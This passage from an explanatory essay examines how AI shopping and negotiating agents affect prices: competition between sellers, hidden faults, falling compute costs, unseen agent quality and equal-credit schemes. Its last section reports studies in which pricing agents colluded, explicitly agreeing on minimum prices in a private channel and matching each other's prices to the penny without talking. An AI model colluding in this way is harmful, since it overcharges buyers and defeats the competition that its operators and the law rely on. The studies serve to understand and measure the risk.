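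If sellers keep undercutting each other until only one is left, the price ends up near the second-lowest limit, where a seller's limit is the lowest price they will accept. With n sellers whose limits are equally likely to be anything from $40 to $80, the average price is 40 + 80/(n + 1) dollars, which is $60 with three sellers, $50 with seven and $45 with fifteen. Most of the benefit comes from the first few rivals, and the formula doesn't depend on how well the sellers haggle.

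The buyer's agent still has to compare the quotes, but that is much easier than bargaining, and ordinary software can do it. This is probably the best part of the optimistic case, at least for goods that several people sell.

Hidden faults make competition much less helpful. Suppose one bicycle in ten has a cracked frame and is worth only $10 to anyone, so its owner can afford to undercut other sellers. An agent that can't spot cracks and always takes the lowest quote will buy a cracked bicycle 10 percent of the time if it approaches one seller and 52 percent of the time if it approaches seven. Approaching more sellers protects a weak agent from hard bargaining but exposes it to more adverse selection, unless it can inspect or return the goods.

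### Why cheap search did not equalise prices

Price differences between sellers largely survived the Internet, though many economists had expected easy comparison to eliminate them. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that people's time also became more valuable, so they were still reluctant to spend it searching. Agents would remove that obstacle, but two others would remain. Sellers' products differ, and better matching of products to tastes can make buyers less willing to switch to a cheaper one. Sellers can also make prices harder to compare. A shop might advertise a bicycle for $50 and then add $15 for pedals and $12 for "preparation". Shahidi and colleagues expect such tactics to become more sophisticated as agents improve, and a weak agent is more likely to miss the extra charges.

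When searching is easy, agents can also send too many enquiries. Shahidi and colleagues cite employers flooded with AI-written job applications, and Cloudflare, an internet company that lets websites charge automated visitors. If each bicycle seller charged $1 for a quote, the buyer's agent would do best to stop at eight sellers, because asking a ninth would lower the expected price by only 89 cents.

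Platforms may block outside agents and make customers use the platforms' own. Shahidi and colleagues therefore want regulators to protect access to essential infrastructure and require systems to work together. Competition may need a fair amount of regulation before it can replace other rules.

### A thirteenth of the price after a year

Strong agents may soon be cheap enough for nearly everyone. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

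The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Their five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill, but not negotiation. Games may be the closest to bargaining, and the cost for games fell more slowly, by 7- to 10-fold a year.

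At the 13-fold rate, a negotiation that uses $1 of computing today would cost about 8 cents in a year. Someone who can't afford today's best agent could then afford one as good, but by then other people will have something better. If the split of the surplus depends on which agent is stronger, a user who is always a year behind keeps losing, however good the cheap agent becomes. Project Deal fits this pattern, since the effects of a better model on price nearly cancelled when both sides had it. Falling prices would end the disadvantage only if extra ability eventually stopped helping.

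### Where better models stop helping

Extra ability seems to stop preventing outright errors beyond a certain point. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, the middle tier of models already avoided nearly all loss-making deals, so the top tier had almost no room to improve on this. When the three companies' flagship models negotiated with each other, all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement and only three contracts lost money for one side.

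However, a middle-tier model doesn't guarantee its user an equal share of the surplus. GPT-5.2 took more than the middle-tier GPT-5-mini, whether buying or selling. Giving everyone a flagship model wouldn't guarantee equal shares either. Liang and Xu found that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 21 percent of the surplus when it sold to Google's Gemini-3-Pro.

Shahidi and colleagues expect the returns to agent quality to diminish, in which case providers might offer agents free with advertising or bundle them with a phone. But they add that if an agent performs better with more computing power, people with more at stake will pay for more of it. Liang and Xu found that a larger reasoning allowance for GPT-5.2 led to faster agreement but didn't change the split. This is mildly reassuring, though an unchanged split would be unsurprising if both sides had the larger allowance.

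A user with a very weak agent would probably gain a lot from a middling one, mainly by avoiding terrible deals. Whether a further upgrade is worthwhile seems to depend on who the other party is.

### Paying for quality that users cannot see

Competition rewards good providers only if customers can tell which ones they are. Economists use the term *credence quality*, from Darby and Karni (1973), for something customers can't judge even after they have paid for it. For example, a driver whose car runs well after a repair may never learn whether it needed the new part. Bargaining skill is similarly hard to judge, and users in Project Deal mostly didn't notice which model had served them worse.

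Suppose one provider spends 10 cents on computing for each purchase, and a rival spends 50 cents and saves its users an extra $5. Users would pay the additional 40 cents if they could see the saving. If they can't, they choose the cheaper service, and the better provider must downgrade its model or lose customers, which is the same failure Akerlof described in the used-car market.

Falling computing costs reduce the incentive to save money by offering weaker agents. If both providers' costs fell 13-fold, the difference between them would be about 3 cents, hardly worth saving at the users' expense. But providers would still have an incentive to keep agents weak if merchants paid them for customers who overpay.

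Shahidi and colleagues expect users to rely on benchmarks and word of mouth, and to worry that providers will game the benchmarks. Word of mouth won't help much if users don't know they have lost money. Large firms can run their own tests. If the prices of similar contracts typically vary by about 10 percent, a firm that gives 500 contracts to each of two providers can reliably detect a 2 percent difference in price. A household that sells one house a decade can't run such a test and needs someone else to publish results. Competition between providers would therefore work much better alongside the testing that a best-execution duty would require.

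### Equal credits, public agents and matched opponents

*Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes inequalities in whether people have an agent, how good it is, and how many they have. Falling prices should help more people get an agent and perhaps a better one, but differences in number could still matter a great deal. A bicycle dealer with a thousand agents could contact every new seller within minutes, so a family with one equally good agent would find the best bargains gone.

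In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving every user's agent the same starting amount of a virtual currency. Agents would use it to bid for shared resources, such as computing power, valuable data or a place near the front of a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whose *envy test* is met when no one would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own.

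Suppose two families' agents each have 100 credits to bid for pitches at a campsite. One wins the beach pitch for 60 credits, and the other wins a shaded pitch for 40. The result passes the test if neither family would swap its pitch and remaining credits for the other's. If the first agent is weak and pays 95 credits for the beach, its family has 5 left instead of 40. The family might well prefer the shaded pitch and the other family's 60 credits.

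Equal credits therefore equalise budgets but not skill. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that more capable agents may bid better, and that people without agents would need some other protection. The proposal also suits shared resources better than private sales, since someone selling a bicycle, for example, wants dollars, and equal credits don't change how many dollars the buyer's agent gives away.

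*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions two more remedies: baseline services, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar capability. It warns that the problem won't be easy to solve, but also points out that agents could reduce another inequality, the power that online platforms have over their users.

A baseline service might be a publicly funded agent, similar to a lawyer provided through legal aid. It wouldn't need the best model to prevent most loss-making deals. But a widely used public agent would be easy to exploit, because merchants would negotiate with it thousands of times and learn exactly which offers it accepts. Its operator would need to vary its behaviour and replace its model regularly, or let people spend the same public money on a private agent.

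Matching agents by capability could easily backfire. In the earlier example, a buyer with access to seven bicycle sellers pays about $50. If the rule excludes four of them for having strong agents, three remain and the expected price rises to $60. Every merchant could also see from the credential which agents are weak. Matching makes more sense for a negotiation that has to be one-to-one, such as a divorce settlement, where rivals can't protect the weaker side.

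### When sellers' agents stop undercutting each other

Seven sellers protect a weak buyer only if they compete. Sellers who watch each other's prices may instead learn to keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call *tacit collusion*. AI agents could make this more common, because copies of the same model tend to make the same choices.

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with identical costs set prices over several rounds, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. The private agreements are clear evidence of collusion. The price-matching is more ambiguous, because strong competition can also make prices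 identical and Anthropic doesn't report how high the matched prices were. It also doesn't report how many times it ran the game.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the price increases using DeepSeek-R1 agents that couldn't talk to each other. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. If the competitive price of a bicycle were $50, three such sellers would charge $68, nearly as much as the weak agent paid in one-to-one haggling, and five would charge $51.50.

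Five sellers may not always be enough, because the result depends on the model. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four sellers, all using cheap models with little or no reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make, Gemini agents 72 percent and DeepSeek agents 24 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano captured none, but only because its prices rose above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

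Using a variety of models does not reliably prevent collusion either. Lee found that mixing models did not by itself reduce collusion, though a market with four different models was less collusive than the average single-model market. A capability gap between sellers also doesn't necessarily help buyers. When Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, prices still rose by 21 percent, as the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

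How a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that agents kept prices high when they set a price every round and saw the full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their pricing less often moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

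These are simulations, but ordinary pricing software has produced a similar effect in practice. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Collusion may not require sellers to copy each other. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit shopping agents' biases. For instance, if agents favour the first item on a list, a platform can charge more for that position and the seller can raise its price to cover the fee.

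Private sellers of a single used bicycle have little opportunity to collude because they won't meet the same rivals again, but shops that sell the same phone every day have much more. Public prices help buyers' agents find the cheapest shop, but they also help sellers' agents match each other's prices. The advantage of haggling is that a shop can give one customer a discount its rivals never see. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two sellers less information about its rival's past prices, the price increase fell from 22 to 7 percent. A buyer's agent that asks several shops for quotes and keeps them private may therefore get better prices than one that only reads the public list.
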